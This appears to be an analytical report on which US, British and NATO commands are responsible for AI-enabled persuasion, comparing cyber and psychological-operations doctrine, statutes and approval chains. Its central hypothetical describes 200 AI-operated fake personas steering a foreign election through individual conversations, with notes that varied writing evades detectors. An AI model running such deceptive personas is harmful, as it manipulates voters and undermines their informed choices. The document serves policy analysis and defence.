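# Who is responsible for AI-enabled persuasion? Cyber and information operations commands in the United States, Britain, NATO, Russia and China

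## Cyber, information and psychological operations, and where AI persuasion falls between them

Most large armed forces have some people who attack and defend computer networks and others who try to change what foreign audiences think. In the United States, Cyber Command, which dates from 2010, does the first job, and Special Operations Command leads on the second. Britain, NATO, Russia and China each divide the work differently. Generative AI, software that writes text and holds conversations, makes these jobs harder to separate, because one system can run a fake account, write its posts and answer the people who reply. AI-enabled persuasion is the use of this software to write or personalise messages, or hold conversations, meant to change minds. Because it uses networks to influence opinion, both kinds of command have some claim to it, and each could reasonably leave it to the other.

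### Three kinds of operation

A cyber operation is an action in or through computer networks to gain access, steal, disrupt or defend. In a routine defensive operation, a team finds an intruder on a military network, cuts the connection and repairs the damage. The Pentagon authorised an offensive one, Operation Glowing Symphony, in late 2016 to deny the Islamic State use of the internet, according to the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force ARES Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018). *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*, by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, describes how American operators got into the group's media accounts, removed material and locked the owners out.

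A psychological operation (PSYOP) is a planned message to a foreign audience meant to change its attitudes or behaviour. Familiar examples are leaflets that tell enemy soldiers how to surrender, and loudspeaker and radio broadcasts that warn civilians away from dangerous areas. An air strike may terrify a garrison, but under *Military Information Support Operations*, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 manual, it counts as a PSYOP only if its main aim was to influence people. In 2010 the Pentagon renamed PSYOP "military information support operations" (MISO) because Robert Gates, then defense secretary, thought the older term suggested brainwashing and deceit. It used the new name until December 2025.

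An information operation is the coordinated military use of several tools (messages, deception, electronic warfare, cyber) to affect an adversary's decisions while protecting one's own. In a simple example cited in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Reaching the Tipping Point*, Russian forces in the Donbas sent text messages immediately after artillery strikes, and the shelling gave the messages their force.

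One act can fit all three definitions because "cyber" refers to a medium, "psychological" to a purpose, and "information operation" to a way of combining tools. Glowing Symphony came close to fitting all three. The CCDCOE reports that once its operators controlled the media accounts, they began a phase aimed at psychological impact.

"Influence campaign" is a broader term for any organised attempt by a state or its agents to shift opinion or behaviour abroad, whether soldiers or civilians run it and whether or not they admit to it. "Cognitive warfare", another broad term, is newer and disputed, and refers to sustained efforts to affect how people perceive, reason and decide. People inside and outside the Pentagon often use several of these labels interchangeably. In *Doctrinal Confusion and Cultural Dysfunction in the Pentagon* (2020), the Stanford scholar Herbert Lin argues that this confusion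 hampers recruitment, because a force that cannot say what a mission involves will struggle to find the right people for it.

### Why armed forces keep them apart

The separation between cyber and information operations is fairly recent. American joint doctrine of 1998 grouped hacking, jamming, deception and psychological operations together as information operations, and a general on the Joint Staff said then that thousands of service members did such work, according to *Joint Staff Releases Information Operations Doctrine* from DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. After Cyber Command was created, network operations left that group and got their own doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports a concern that this created a "stovepipe" and made closely related forces harder to coordinate.

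Cyber and psychological operations are separate partly because they require different skills. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Lin (2021) said that cyber forces had learned how to deliver information, while Special Operations Command had learned what to put in it from long experience with foreign cultures. Two days earlier, he had searched the federal jobs site for "cyber command" and found 87 listings, none of which asked for anything close to psychology. One search is weak evidence, but Army career paths are consistent with it. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025) traces the origins of the US Army's 2014 decision to break with its usual procedure and create a separate branch for cyber soldiers. PSYOP soldiers train elsewhere, and *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (Wasickanin, 2026) reports that the first class of their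 redesigned course graduated in April 2026.

Hacking and influence operations need different kinds of secrecy. A hacking tool that depends on a flaw in the target's software may be useless once the target learns of it, so hackers try to leave no trace. A message has to reach people to work, but an army may want to hide that it is the sender. Under American law, an effort to influence politics abroad is generally a covert action if the government conceals its role, although traditional military activities are exempt. A covert action needs a presidential finding.

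These operations also differ in authority, the legal or delegated power to approve and carry out a given kind of operation. Lin testified that during the campaign against the Islamic State, a brigadier general or a more junior officer could approve an air strike. A psychological operation needed approval from at least a major general, and one that used the internet or social media needed approval from the Pentagon. Soldiers joked that it was easier to get permission to kill terrorists than to lie to them. Offensive cyber missions also need specific orders, so an operation that combines hacking and persuasion may need two sets of approvals.

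Pentagon policy forbids information operations aimed at audiences in the United States, and PSYOP doctrine covers foreign audiences only. PSYOP soldiers may pass on safety messages after a domestic disaster, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not count this as PSYOP. Because these rules depend on where the audience lives, they are much harder to apply to online posts that anyone can read than to leaflets.

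The categories can still overlap. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Primer* lists "influence" first among its four roles for military cyber operations.

### A campaign of 200 personas

Suppose a foreign state wants to sway an election in a NATO country. It creates 200 personas, which are invented people with names, histories and accounts on several platforms. An AI system operates each persona. A small human staff sets the aims, and the AI does the writing and talking. The campaign has five steps.

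| Step | Discipline that would traditionally claim it | Does it need a break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring accounts and servers | Cyber operations | Rarely; the staff can rent or register them |
| 2. Stealing private documents | Cyber operations, alongside intelligence agencies | Yes |
| 3. Generating messages | Psychological operations | No |
| 4. Holding conversations with individuals | Psychological operations, with a rival claim from intelligence officers who cultivate contacts | No |
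| 5. Measuring the result | Psychological operations, with help from intelligence analysts | No |

The example's 200 personas are far fewer than the thousands that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) think one operator could run. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, coordinate, adapt to reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The 200 personas fit this definition. The similar definition in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) excludes simple botnets and campaigns in which people only use AI to draft their posts.

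Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) built a common model of online abuse in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, drawing on the work of Meta's threat investigators. They observe that spies, election meddlers and sellers of fake sunglasses all have to start by getting online, which requires an internet address and usually an email address or phone number. Network defenders watch for these preparations because hackers make them too.

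The second step, stealing documents, is a cyber command's usual work. It involves breaking into a system, and the owner may notice. The stolen letters give the personas something to talk about, but the campaign can run without them.

The nature of the work changes at step three. A PSYOP unit studies an audience, drafts a series of messages, designs the products and sends them up a chain for approval. The AI system drafts a post for each persona in that persona's voice, on a computer that the staff own or rent, without touching anyone else's network. Lin's division between the people who know delivery and the people who know content disappears here because the software handles both.

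Unlike a leaflet, the personas in step four can answer questions. They talk with individual voters, remember what each one said and return to it later. AI-written text has shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings. A PSYOP commander usually approves a series of messages before release, but this system generates each reply only after the voter writes, so a commander who used it could approve only its instructions.

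For step five, PSYOP units have relied on polls, focus groups and intelligence reports. In Afghanistan, one American task force had a detachment for this work, including social scientists, media analysts and cultural advisers. The personas can read the replies they get. Schroeder and colleagues predict that swarms will test many small variations and spread the ones that work. The results shape the next round of messages, and steps three to five can repeat for months without a return to the first two.

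### Why a cyber command may not notice

A cyber command's defensive work starts from a threat to a network. In *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve defensive missions for threats that have breached security measures or are about to, and American standing orders cover only the Pentagon's own network. The 200 personas breach no security measures, since they log in with their own passwords and use the platforms much as any customer does. Their false identities may violate a platform's rules, but *The threat landscape*, from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, describes foreign information manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour". Similarly, when their own staff send an e-mail in support of an information objective, the Joint Chiefs class it as a "cyberspace-enabled activity", which is not a cyber mission and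 needs no special authority.

A cyber command could still take an interest, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff count online identities, human or automated, as one of the three layers of cyberspace. Network defenders would also have a lead if careless staff rented a server that hackers had used before, or left traces during the theft in step two. They might not follow it far, though. Nimmo and Hutchins warn that a framework designed for one type of threat can miss the other parts of an operation, and investigators who look only at the theft would classify the case as espionage. If the campaign opens new accounts and steals nothing, defenders have no lead.

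The boundary between steps two and three is a seam, the point where one body's responsibility ends and another's begins. A seam does little harm if another body takes over the task. There is a gap if no body does, and duplication if several perform the task with none in charge.

### Defence and offensive use

Whether anyone takes on steps three to five depends on whether the job is offence or defence. Offence means a state's own forces running personas against foreign audiences. Defence means finding hostile personas, stopping them, or warning the people they talk to.

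A PSYOP command is the obvious candidate for offensive use because it knows audiences and has a procedure for getting messages approved. It is a much weaker candidate for defence. Lin points out that the American definition of PSYOP leaves out counter-propaganda and does not explicitly allow for the possibility that Americans are the target of someone else's PSYOP. The voters in the example are also citizens of another country, whose government would normally have to ask for help before American or British forces did anything on its networks.

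Skill at offence does not protect people at home either. Lin told Congress that offensive information warfare would not help to defend the American population, and that it would challenge authoritarian governments where they are strong, because they already control much of what their people read. A cyber command could instead try to knock out the servers behind the 200 personas. Under the 2018 American manual this would probably count as an offensive mission, even if the motive was protective, because the posts do not threaten any defended network. The attack would interrupt the campaign only until the staff rented new servers, and voters who had spent weeks talking to a persona would not learn what it was.

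### What each kind of evidence can show

Published doctrine and law show what governments intend. A manual is not a record of what forces did, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances. A published manual may also be out of date. The Pentagon revised its cyber manual in December 2022, but only holders of its access cards can read the new edition, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023), so outsiders have only the 2018 text.

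Orders and budgets show which body received the task, the people and the money. Civilian agencies' records can show the same for bodies outside the armed forces. An office with a budget may still achieve little, and a secret programme may have no public budget line. Audits come closest to showing performance, because auditors check what a body did against what it was supposed to do, but they cover only a past period and the questions the auditors chose to ask.

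Exposed campaigns show only the methods of operators who got caught. The EEAS counted more than 500 incidents in 2024, involving at least 38,000 accounts on 25 platforms, and in *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations* it calls the openly attributed channels "only the tip of the iceberg". The 200 personas would add about half a percent to those accounts. Detectors have traditionally looked for accounts that behave too much alike, so a campaign whose personas all write differently is less likely to be caught and counted.

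Participants in persuasion experiments read the message, but a voter scrolling through a feed may never see it. During Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this finding but caution that the operation also aimed to spread distrust. They attribute part of its limits to the cost and slow pace of human staff, which AI could remove.

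## What American doctrine and law assign to each command

Three kinds of text divide cyber and information operations among American commands: statutes passed by Congress, directives that the Pentagon's civilian leaders issue under those statutes, and manuals that the Joint Chiefs of Staff publish for planners. Commanders take their authority from the law and from orders of the President or the defense secretary, so a manual can describe a task without authorizing it. The texts date from 1986 to 2022 and do not always draw the line between hacking and persuasion in the same place.

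### Five pillars under one coordinator

In their 1998 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined information operations as actions to affect an adversary's information and information systems while defending one's own. Lin remarks that this is very close to what the Pentagon now calls cyberspace operations. The next edition, *Information Operations* (2006), listed five "core capabilities", also known as pillars: electronic warfare (jamming and other military uses of the radio spectrum), computer network operations (the newest of the five), PSYOP, military deception and operations security, which means keeping from an enemy the details that would give a plan away.

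Under that manual, network specialists and PSYOP officers were supposed to plan together. A regional headquarters normally had an information operations cell in its operations staff, with a representative from each speciality. The President had made the head of Strategic Command, which also runs the nuclear forces, responsible for coordinating all five pillars in operations that crossed regional boundaries. Strategic Command could carry out network attacks itself, and Special Operations Command organised PSYOP in support. A plan that combined a network break-in with a message campaign in two regions therefore had one coordinator below the defense secretary, although regional commanders still ran their own operations.

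The 2006 manual also gave PSYOP a near-monopoly on influencing foreign audiences directly through radio, print and other media. According to the Joint Chiefs, no other Pentagon operation had this authority. They also required a slow approval process. Before any message could go out, a commander needed an approved programme, authority to execute it, and delegated authority to approve individual products such as leaflets.

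The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Operations* (2012) dropped the list of pillars. It defined information operations by their intended result, an effect on an adversary's decisions, and let commanders combine any "information-related capabilities" that would produce it. Cyber Command had existed for two years by then. Its own manual, Joint Publication 3-12, followed in February 2013 and stayed classified until the 2018 edition.

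In that edition the Joint Chiefs define a cyberspace operation as one whose primary purpose is to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace. They sort all such operations into three missions: running the Pentagon's own networks, defending them (or others, on orders), and projecting power through foreign networks. None of these missions is persuasion, but the Joint Chiefs describe cyberspace as a medium that PSYOP and deception may use, much as PSYOP uses radio. They also allow that some operations in the information environment may consist of cyber operations alone, so the PSYOP monopoly of 2006 had weakened. They warn that poor coordination can produce "redundant or conflicting information activities", which is duplication in the sense used here.

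### What the 2022 manual changed

The Joint Staff issued Joint Publication 3-04, *Information in Joint Operations*, on 14 September 2022 but did not release it to the public, as DefenseScoop's *DOD publishes revised doctrine on information* reported, so outsiders depend on summaries. The most authoritative summary comes from the Congressional Research Service. The Lightning Press' *Operations in the Information Environment (OIE)*, a commercial handbook for soldiers, gives a nearly identical definition with more detail.

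The new manual replaced the last edition of *Information Operations*. The Joint Chiefs now speak of "operations in the information environment", and they planned to remove "information operations" from the Pentagon's dictionary. The change goes further than the name. In 2006 they sorted the work by tool. Now they sort it by task, and the Lightning Press handbook describes who normally does each:

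| Task | Audience or target | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Domestic and foreign audiences | Public affairs, with help from civil affairs, cyber and PSYOP forces |
| Influence | Foreign people whose behaviour matters to the commander | PSYOP, civil-military operations, cyber operations, deception, operations security |
| Attack and exploit | An opponent's information, networks and systems | Cyber and electronic warfare forces; sometimes bombing or ground manoeuvre |
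| Protect | Friendly information and networks, and the force's will to fight | No single lead in the handbook extract |

AI-enabled persuasion of a foreign audience fits easily under "influence", whoever operates the software. Classifying it was harder under the old definitions, because a planner first had to decide whether a chatbot was a network tool or a PSYOP product. Under the new scheme, however, several kinds of force contribute to influence, and neither summary names one of them as the lead. The handbook requires units to carry out influence tasks "in accordance with approved authorities", which are set out in statutes and directives that still follow the old division.

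The services have also taken up the manual unevenly. Austin Branch, a former Pentagon information policy official, told DefenseScoop in 2022 that there was "still a long way to go for implementation". The Marine Corps had already published its own information doctrine, while the Army was still drafting a version under the label "information advantage". The Air Force aligned its *Information in Air Force Operations* with the new joint manual, but noted that joint doctrine does not recognise "information warfare" in the sense airmen use it.

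Pentagon strategies also kept cyber forces apart. In one information strategy, the Department of Defense left the question of how to staff, train and equip cyber forces to a separate Cyber Strategy. In the next, the Department of Defense (2023) promised to better integrate and oversee information forces.

### Who may approve what

Congress created Special Operations Command in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for special operations forces* makes preparing special operations forces for their missions the command's principal function. It lists nine special operations activities, including raids, PSYOP and humanitarian assistance. Each counts only "insofar as it relates to special operations", so Congress has not reserved all military persuasion for the command. Special Operations Command trains and equips PSYOP soldiers, but the commander of the region where a mission takes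 place is in charge of it unless the President or the defense secretary directs otherwise.

The Department of Defense directive *Information Operations (IO)* (2013) requires a civilian, the under secretary for policy, to review and approve every PSYOP programme that a combatant command wants to run in peacetime or in a contingency short of declared war. The United States last declared war in 1942, so in practice this covers nearly every such programme. Combatant commanders, the four-star officers who each run a region or a worldwide function, have to integrate the various tools and ask in advance for the authorities they will need.

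The same directive makes Special Operations Command the "joint proponent" for PSYOP, the body that speaks for a capability across the services, and gives Strategic Command that role for computer network operations. Strategic Command's assignment was soon out of date. The Department of Defense last amended the directive in May 2017, and the Joint Chiefs' 2018 cyber manual treats Cyber Command as a full combatant command with its own responsibilities. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is the proponent for information operations as a whole and delegated the daily work to a deputy director on the Joint Staff, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction. As a staff officer, the deputy director can write policy and settle some disputes but does not command the forces involved.

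Cyber Command's commander controls most American cyber forces that the services do not keep for themselves. The Joint Chiefs give the command three missions: protecting the Pentagon's networks, defending the country from attack in cyberspace, and supporting other combatant commanders. It supports those commanders by assigning combat mission teams to the regional and functional commands and placing planners on their staffs. The President or the defense secretary authorises execute orders that permit particular kinds of operation. When a cyber operation has effects in several regions, Cyber Command leads and the regional commanders support it. When the effects are limited to one region, the order specifies who supports whom.

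Two advisers to the defense secretary oversee these commands. Under the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor* (2019), a Senate-confirmed official must advise on all aspects of information operations, oversee their policy, planning and resources, and supervise "the deterrence of, conduct of, and defense against" them. The adviser must also maintain a full-time team of specialists from across the department and coordinate with the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which has since closed. The principal cyber adviser covers a narrower field but has more direct authority, exercising "authority, direction, and control" under the U.S. Code (2022) over the administration and support of Cyber Command, including its readiness, specialised equipment and civilian staff. The assistant secretary for special operations and low intensity conflict has an equivalent role over Special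 Operations Command.

In the 2019 statute, Congress gave the information adviser no similar authority over any command. It also ordered a strategy review and told the adviser to "fully collaborate" with the cyber counterpart on the review's cyber matters. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon took two years to establish the information post, and a source familiar with the 2022 manual partly blamed this for delays in carrying out the Joint Staff's plans.

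| Body | Power over persuasion | Power over network operations |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Approves PSYOP programmes short of declared war | Gives policy guidance |
| Regional combatant commander | Plans and runs PSYOP in the region | Plans for cyber operations and requests support |
| Special Operations Command | Trains PSYOP forces; coordinates PSYOP across the services | None in the special operations statute's list |
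| Cyber Command | May provide the medium and the access | Commands most cyber forces |
| Principal information operations adviser | Oversees and supervises | Collaborates with the cyber adviser |
| Principal cyber adviser | None in the cyber statute | Controls Cyber Command's administration and support |

Part of the approval chain is not public. The Pentagon's detailed PSYOP rules are in *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), a controlled document that only people with Pentagon credentials can open.

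### Section 1631 and covert action

Covert action needs a finding by the President, but "traditional military activities" are exempt. Leaflets over a battlefield clearly fit that exemption. A false news site that soldiers run in a country at peace is a harder case, because the government conceals its role and there is no battle nearby.

In December 2019, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020. Section 1631, set out in a note to the U.S. Code, affirms that the defense secretary may conduct military operations in the information environment, including clandestine ones, to defend the United States, its allies and its interests. It expressly covers responses to a foreign power's "malicious influence activities" against the country or an American. It also covers operations short of hostilities, and outside areas of active hostilities, for purposes such as influence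 and deterrence. The section classes clandestine military operations of this kind as traditional military activities, which exempts them from the covert-action process.

The definition of a clandestine operation sets two conditions. The President or the defense secretary must authorise the operation, and it must fall into one of four groups:

- operations under a military plan that either of them has approved
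- operations to deter or defend against attacks or malicious influence
- support for hostilities or other operations that involve American forces
- support for operations short of hostilities, in places without fighting, for purposes such as influence

The fourth group is wide enough to include a campaign of false personas in a peaceful country. But Congress added that nothing in the section changes the secretary's authority or authorises any specific operation. Section 1631 is best read as confirming a power that Congress believed the secretary already had, and removing a legal doubt about using it in secret.

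The section gives this power to the secretary without choosing between Cyber Command and Special Operations Command, and either could carry out such an operation under the right orders. Congress told the Pentagon to study the choice. The department had to review its information forces, identify missing capabilities, settle on common terms, and decide which combat capabilities, from a list that included cyber warfare and PSYOP, would count as part of this work. It also had to assess the case for an Army Information Warfare Command.

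In return for the wider freedom, Congress requires the secretary to brief the defence committees every quarter on significant operations, including all clandestine ones, broken down by command. A provision added to the U.S. Code in December 2022 also requires written notice within 48 hours after a command executes a new PSYOP plan or changes the scope of an old one. The notice must describe the target audience, methods, people involved, cost, expected duration and desired outcome. These reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees, while the intelligence committees oversee covert action. A set of false personas could therefore be reported to different members of Congress depending on whether soldiers or intelligence officers ran it.

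### Messages that reach Americans

Four American rules protect domestic audiences, and they use different tests. The Department of Defense's 2013 directive bans information operations aimed at audiences in the United States, as well as attempts to manipulate what people there think or do. The 2022 provision in the U.S. Code bars the Pentagon from spending money on a clandestine PSYOP "designed to influence" American political processes or policies, the opinions of United States persons, or media that American organisations produce for them. An older statute bans domestic "publicity or propaganda" by the Pentagon, but Congress never defined those words, and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear how the ban applies to operations in the information environment. The fourth rule requires the information operations adviser to run a process to reduce the risk that United States persons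 will see material meant only for foreigners.

The directive protects people according to where they are. The funding ban protects United States persons, a term that in surveillance law includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. The ban's wording therefore covers an American student in Berlin, but the directive's does not. Both rules depend on the operator's intent, so an operation does not become unlawful merely because an American reads a post meant for foreigners. The adviser's process concerns exposure, whatever the operator intended.

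Chatbots make it harder to distinguish between targeting Americans and reaching them by accident. A leaflet that blows across a border keeps the same text, but if an American answers a chatbot's persona, the next message replies to that American. A commander could argue that the operation as a whole was still designed for foreigners, and the words "designed to influence" leave room for this. The argument would be much weaker if the software had detected that the person was American and carried on. An instruction to end such conversations would be an obvious safeguard, but the public texts contain no such requirement.

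The rules also limit defence. Lin told Congress that foreign and domestic falsehoods increasingly resemble each other, so action against one affects the other. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Russian media promoted a claim that the left-wing Antifa movement had provoked it, which had also aired on Rush Limbaugh's American radio show. In Lin's view, any domestic action to suppress the claim would conflict with the First Amendment, even though no evidence supported the claim. He also cited a finding that about 20 percent of Facebook posts about the QAnon conspiracy theory in 2020 and early 2021 came from outside the United States. This implies that about 80 percent were domestic, and no military operation could target those.

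### Does the Pentagon confuse hacking with persuasion?

Lin (2020) argues that cyber and psychological operations have been muddled together, and that this matters for which command gets the job of persuasion. He wrote *On the Integration of Psychological Operations with Cyber Operations* after the Washington Post reported in December 2019 that Cyber Command was developing ways to threaten to expose sensitive personal data about senior Russian officials and oligarchs if Moscow interfered in the 2020 election. Getting the data would involve hacking, but the threat would work only on the target's mind. Lin recounts that Lieutenant General Stephen Fogarty, then head of Army Cyber Command, had said that sometimes the best thing he could do "on the cyber side" was to deliver a message. Lin agreed but doubted that cyber forces knew what the message should be.

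Lin's evidence that the terms are confused is strong because it comes from the manuals. The definition of "information operations" resembled hacking in 1998, listed PSYOP and deception among its five pillars by 2006, and named no fixed set of activities after 2012. Lin suspects that the confusion arises partly because soldiers respect tanks, infantry and warships more than work that does not involve force, so few officers study the vocabulary closely. Information became a joint function, one of the basic categories of military activity alongside intelligence and firepower, only in the last decade. That timing fits his explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the internet had made information more important.

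There is a good case for keeping specialist commands even if Lin is right about the confusion. His argument rests on a difference in expertise, and a merger could dilute both kinds. Cyber Command would still need people who can break into networks, and a combined command under a technical leader might give persuasion even less attention than it gets now. A merger may not end the confusion either, since the 2006 manual, from the five-pillar period, put both specialities in one planning cell and Lin still found the resulting doctrine muddled. Separate approval chains are also useful because a general with the authority to order a break-in may not have good judgment about what to tell a foreign population.

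Specialists in the two fields can still work together, though. Lin acknowledges that Cyber Command had some PSYOP experts on its staff and calls its first use of cyber operations for psychological effect commendable, but he complains that the Pentagon's technical culture makes it hard to go further. Exchanging staff would address part of that complaint without a merger, but it would not settle who is in charge when the two specialities disagree.

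Sarah White (2023) instead attributes the shifting vocabulary to the Army's own organisation, which she argues shaped its doctrine. By her account, Army Cyber Command announced in the autumn of 2020 that "information advantage" had replaced "information warfare", the seventh change in the Army's terminology for the subject. Other Army organisations then tried to work out what the new concept meant, while still using the older terms interchangeably with it. A year before the change, the Army Times had reported that the command wanted to call itself Army Information Warfare Command.

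The rival explanation is that doctrine changes in response to the threat. The U.S. Army's later doctrine, *Information*, says the service had to change because its main adversaries now have many of the same information capabilities and are willing to use them. Both explanations predict new doctrine after 2010, so the dates alone cannot show which is right. Comparing the services is more useful. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps faced the same adversaries under the same joint manuals, yet the Army chose "information advantage", the Air Force kept "information warfare" and the Marines made "information" a doctrine of its own. White's argument can explain that variety, which a common threat cannot easily do. But it does not fit every change, since PSYOP was renamed in 2010 for reasons of public image.

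If organisation does shape doctrine, advocates of a merger can argue that separate commands will keep writing separate manuals however often the Joint Chiefs call for integration. Defenders of specialist commands can answer that a command writes best about the work it does. The cyber manual supports them to some extent, because it precisely defines its missions and who leads each one, while the broad terms meant to join everything together have kept changing.

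### The persona campaign under American rules

If American forces secretly ran the 200-persona campaign themselves against a foreign population outside any war, they would first need accounts and servers. PSYOP staff could register the accounts and rent the servers from openly available services. This would probably count as a "cyberspace-enabled activity", like the staff e-mail described earlier, and would need no cyber mission order. Taking over other people's accounts would require an order because it would be a break-in.

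A Cyber Command combat mission team would be responsible for stealing documents in support of the regional commander, under an order that derives from the President or the defense secretary. Special Operations Command could not do it under its founding statute alone, because that statute gives no authority for activities that would require notice to the intelligence committees if the Pentagon carried them out as intelligence work.

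Message writing brings in the PSYOP approval chain. The under secretary for policy would have to approve the programme, the regional commander would have to approve the plan, and the secretary would have to notify Congress within 48 hours after the plan's execution. Under Section 1631, the President would not need to make a covert-action finding. The process is poorly suited to approving individual messages. An officer could approve the personas' instructions and a sample of their output, but no public text establishes whether this would be enough. The controlled instruction of 2016 may cover delegation, although it predates today's conversational systems.

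The Department of Defense directive requires that gathering information from people to support information operations stay separate from authorised human intelligence, the work of officers who recruit and question sources. A persona that asks a voter about family, job and political doubts, and remembers the answers, is gathering information from a person. The directive would therefore require PSYOP staff to coordinate with intelligence staff, and an intelligence officer might reasonably object if the persona had befriended a potential source.

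The directive requires every information programme to include an explicit way to compare results with expectations. In this campaign the same software would measure reactions and change the messages within minutes. Congress would not receive a new notice each time, because the duty arises only when the scope of a plan changes. Switching to a different group of voters might count as such a change, but a new tone or argument probably would not, even if it altered what thousands of people heard.

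A regional commander could lead all five steps in one country, with Cyber Command and PSYOP forces in support. If the personas worked across several regions, Cyber Command would lead the network operations. Special Operations Command would coordinate the PSYOP, a weaker role than leading it, and regional commanders would keep responsibility for messages in their own regions. The public texts do not clearly assign any command Strategic Command's old task of coordinating all the pillars across regions. The defense secretary would be the lowest-ranking official with authority over the whole campaign.

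If a hostile state instead ran the personas against voters in a NATO country, Section 1631 would allow the secretary to act in defence of allies, and American operators could secretly try to disrupt or mislead the hostile staff abroad. Congress has not assigned that task to a particular command, so it would depend on an order. If the target were an American election and the hostile state stole a political party's e-mails, the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice would lead the response to a significant cyber incident, and the Joint Chiefs place the Pentagon in support. Nobody in the military would have the job of contacting voters to rebut the personas. PSYOP units may not target American voters. Military public affairs officers may correct false claims about the armed forces, but that is a much narrower task than finding the 200 personas and warning everyone who has talked to them.

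According to a summary on PolicyEd, Lin does consider the Pentagon well placed to protect service members and their families from information warfare. The 2022 manual may have filled part of the gap he found in PSYOP doctrine, since the Lightning Press handbook lists protecting the force's will, awareness and understanding among the aims of information work. A commander could use that task to warn soldiers about the personas, but its description does not mention their families or anyone else at home.

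## What British and NATO doctrine assign to each command

NATO has its own headquarters, staffs and networks, but most of its forces belong to its 32 members. Its doctrine therefore has to specify which tasks an alliance commander can order and which a member must offer to perform. A NATO commander can direct persuasion through PSYOP troops that members lend, but only members break into an opponent's systems. British forces use the same manuals, with some additions. The Ministry of Defence adopts NATO doctrine where it can and adds British text in marked boxes, which take precedence where terms differ, according to the British edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023).

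### Which manuals are in force

NATO's senior manual on persuasion is the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Strategic Communications* (2023), which a commercial catalogue lists as current and as the keystone for all information and communication work. NATO uses "strategic communications" to mean making actions, images and words support a single account of what the alliance is doing. It published its information operations manual in January 2023, replacing an earlier edition.

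The status of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations* (2014) is less clear. The British government's web page *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations (AJP-3.10.1)* (2015) marks it as withdrawn and "no longer current". Yet NATO referred readers to it in 2023 and listed it again in its 2024 doctrine on public affairs. The British government's list of alliance manuals, *Allied Joint Publications (AJPs)* (2013), showed no successor when last updated in April 2025. The alliance probably still works from the 2014 text.

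Sources also disagree on whether the 2020 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* is current. One commercial catalogue marks it as superseded. But ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a report on a 2026 paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for the CCDCOE, describes it as current but under review. The trade report is the better evidence because it draws on lawyers who follow the review.

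The PSYOP and cyber manuals predate today's chatbots. In its 2023 information manual, NATO includes one general paragraph on "emerging and disruptive technologies" among the capabilities it describes. There it credits private firms and universities with most of the innovation, but names no particular technology and sets no rule for software that writes or converses.

### Who integrates and who executes

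NATO defines information operations as a staff function that analyses, plans, assesses and integrates information activities. These activities are actions meant to affect people's thinking, and any unit can carry them out. They can include dropping leaflets, jamming a radio link or striking a transmitter. Because the definition depends on purpose, using a chatbot to argue with foreign voters would also qualify, whoever ran it.

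The British edition gives the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh as an example of such activities working together. Azerbaijan periodically cut internet access and controlled its domestic media. As its drones and troops advanced, it spread social media images that suggested Armenian morale was collapsing. Azerbaijan's version of events came to dominate, which helped it win, according to the British edition. However, its military advantage makes it hard to judge how much the images contributed.

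Each NATO military headquarters is supposed to have a strategic communications directorate, where one director of communications oversees the information operations, PSYOP and public affairs staffs. The American Joint Chiefs did not put these messaging professions under one director in their five-pillar period. The NATO directorate does not include cyber specialists, who deal in network access.

The chief of information operations has duties that include analysing audiences, recommending priorities and nominating targets, but not commanding units. If the staff want to weaken an enemy garrison's trust in its leaders, they study the garrison and propose an effect. A working group that meets daily during operations checks the proposal against the rest of the plan, and a strategic communications board, which normally meets weekly, reviews it. A targeting board then weighs it alongside proposed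 air strikes and other actions, and the commander approves the final list.

Cyber planners and information staff are supposed to meet in another forum, the Information Activities Coordination Board. NATO notes that some headquarters have chosen not to convene it and use the other groups instead. Whether the two staffs plan together may therefore depend on which meetings their headquarters holds.

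NATO assigns defence against hostile information more clearly. Countering it is one of the six functions of the information operations staff, who lead the work with help from PSYOP staff. NATO also lists countering disinformation "against audiences of importance to NATO" among PSYOP's contributions. Lin found no such task in the American definition of PSYOP.

The approval process suits a planned message better than a conversation, but NATO also allows for unscripted persuasion by people. It calls a soldier's chance encounter with a local resident a "dynamic engagement". Commanders are supposed to train soldiers for these meetings and give them a simple account of the mission to build on, without approving each sentence. A commander could instruct a chatbot in much the same way. But the comparison is limited because the resident can see that the speaker is a soldier, and one soldier cannot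 hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Why offensive cyber effects come from volunteers

NATO defends its own networks but does not attack anyone else's. When a commander needs an effect on an outside network, a member may offer one under an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies. The alliance approved the arrangement's principles in October 2017 and a working framework in May 2018. Under the cyber manual, NATO requires this route for any effect outside the networks it owns or has permission to enter, even for a defensive purpose.

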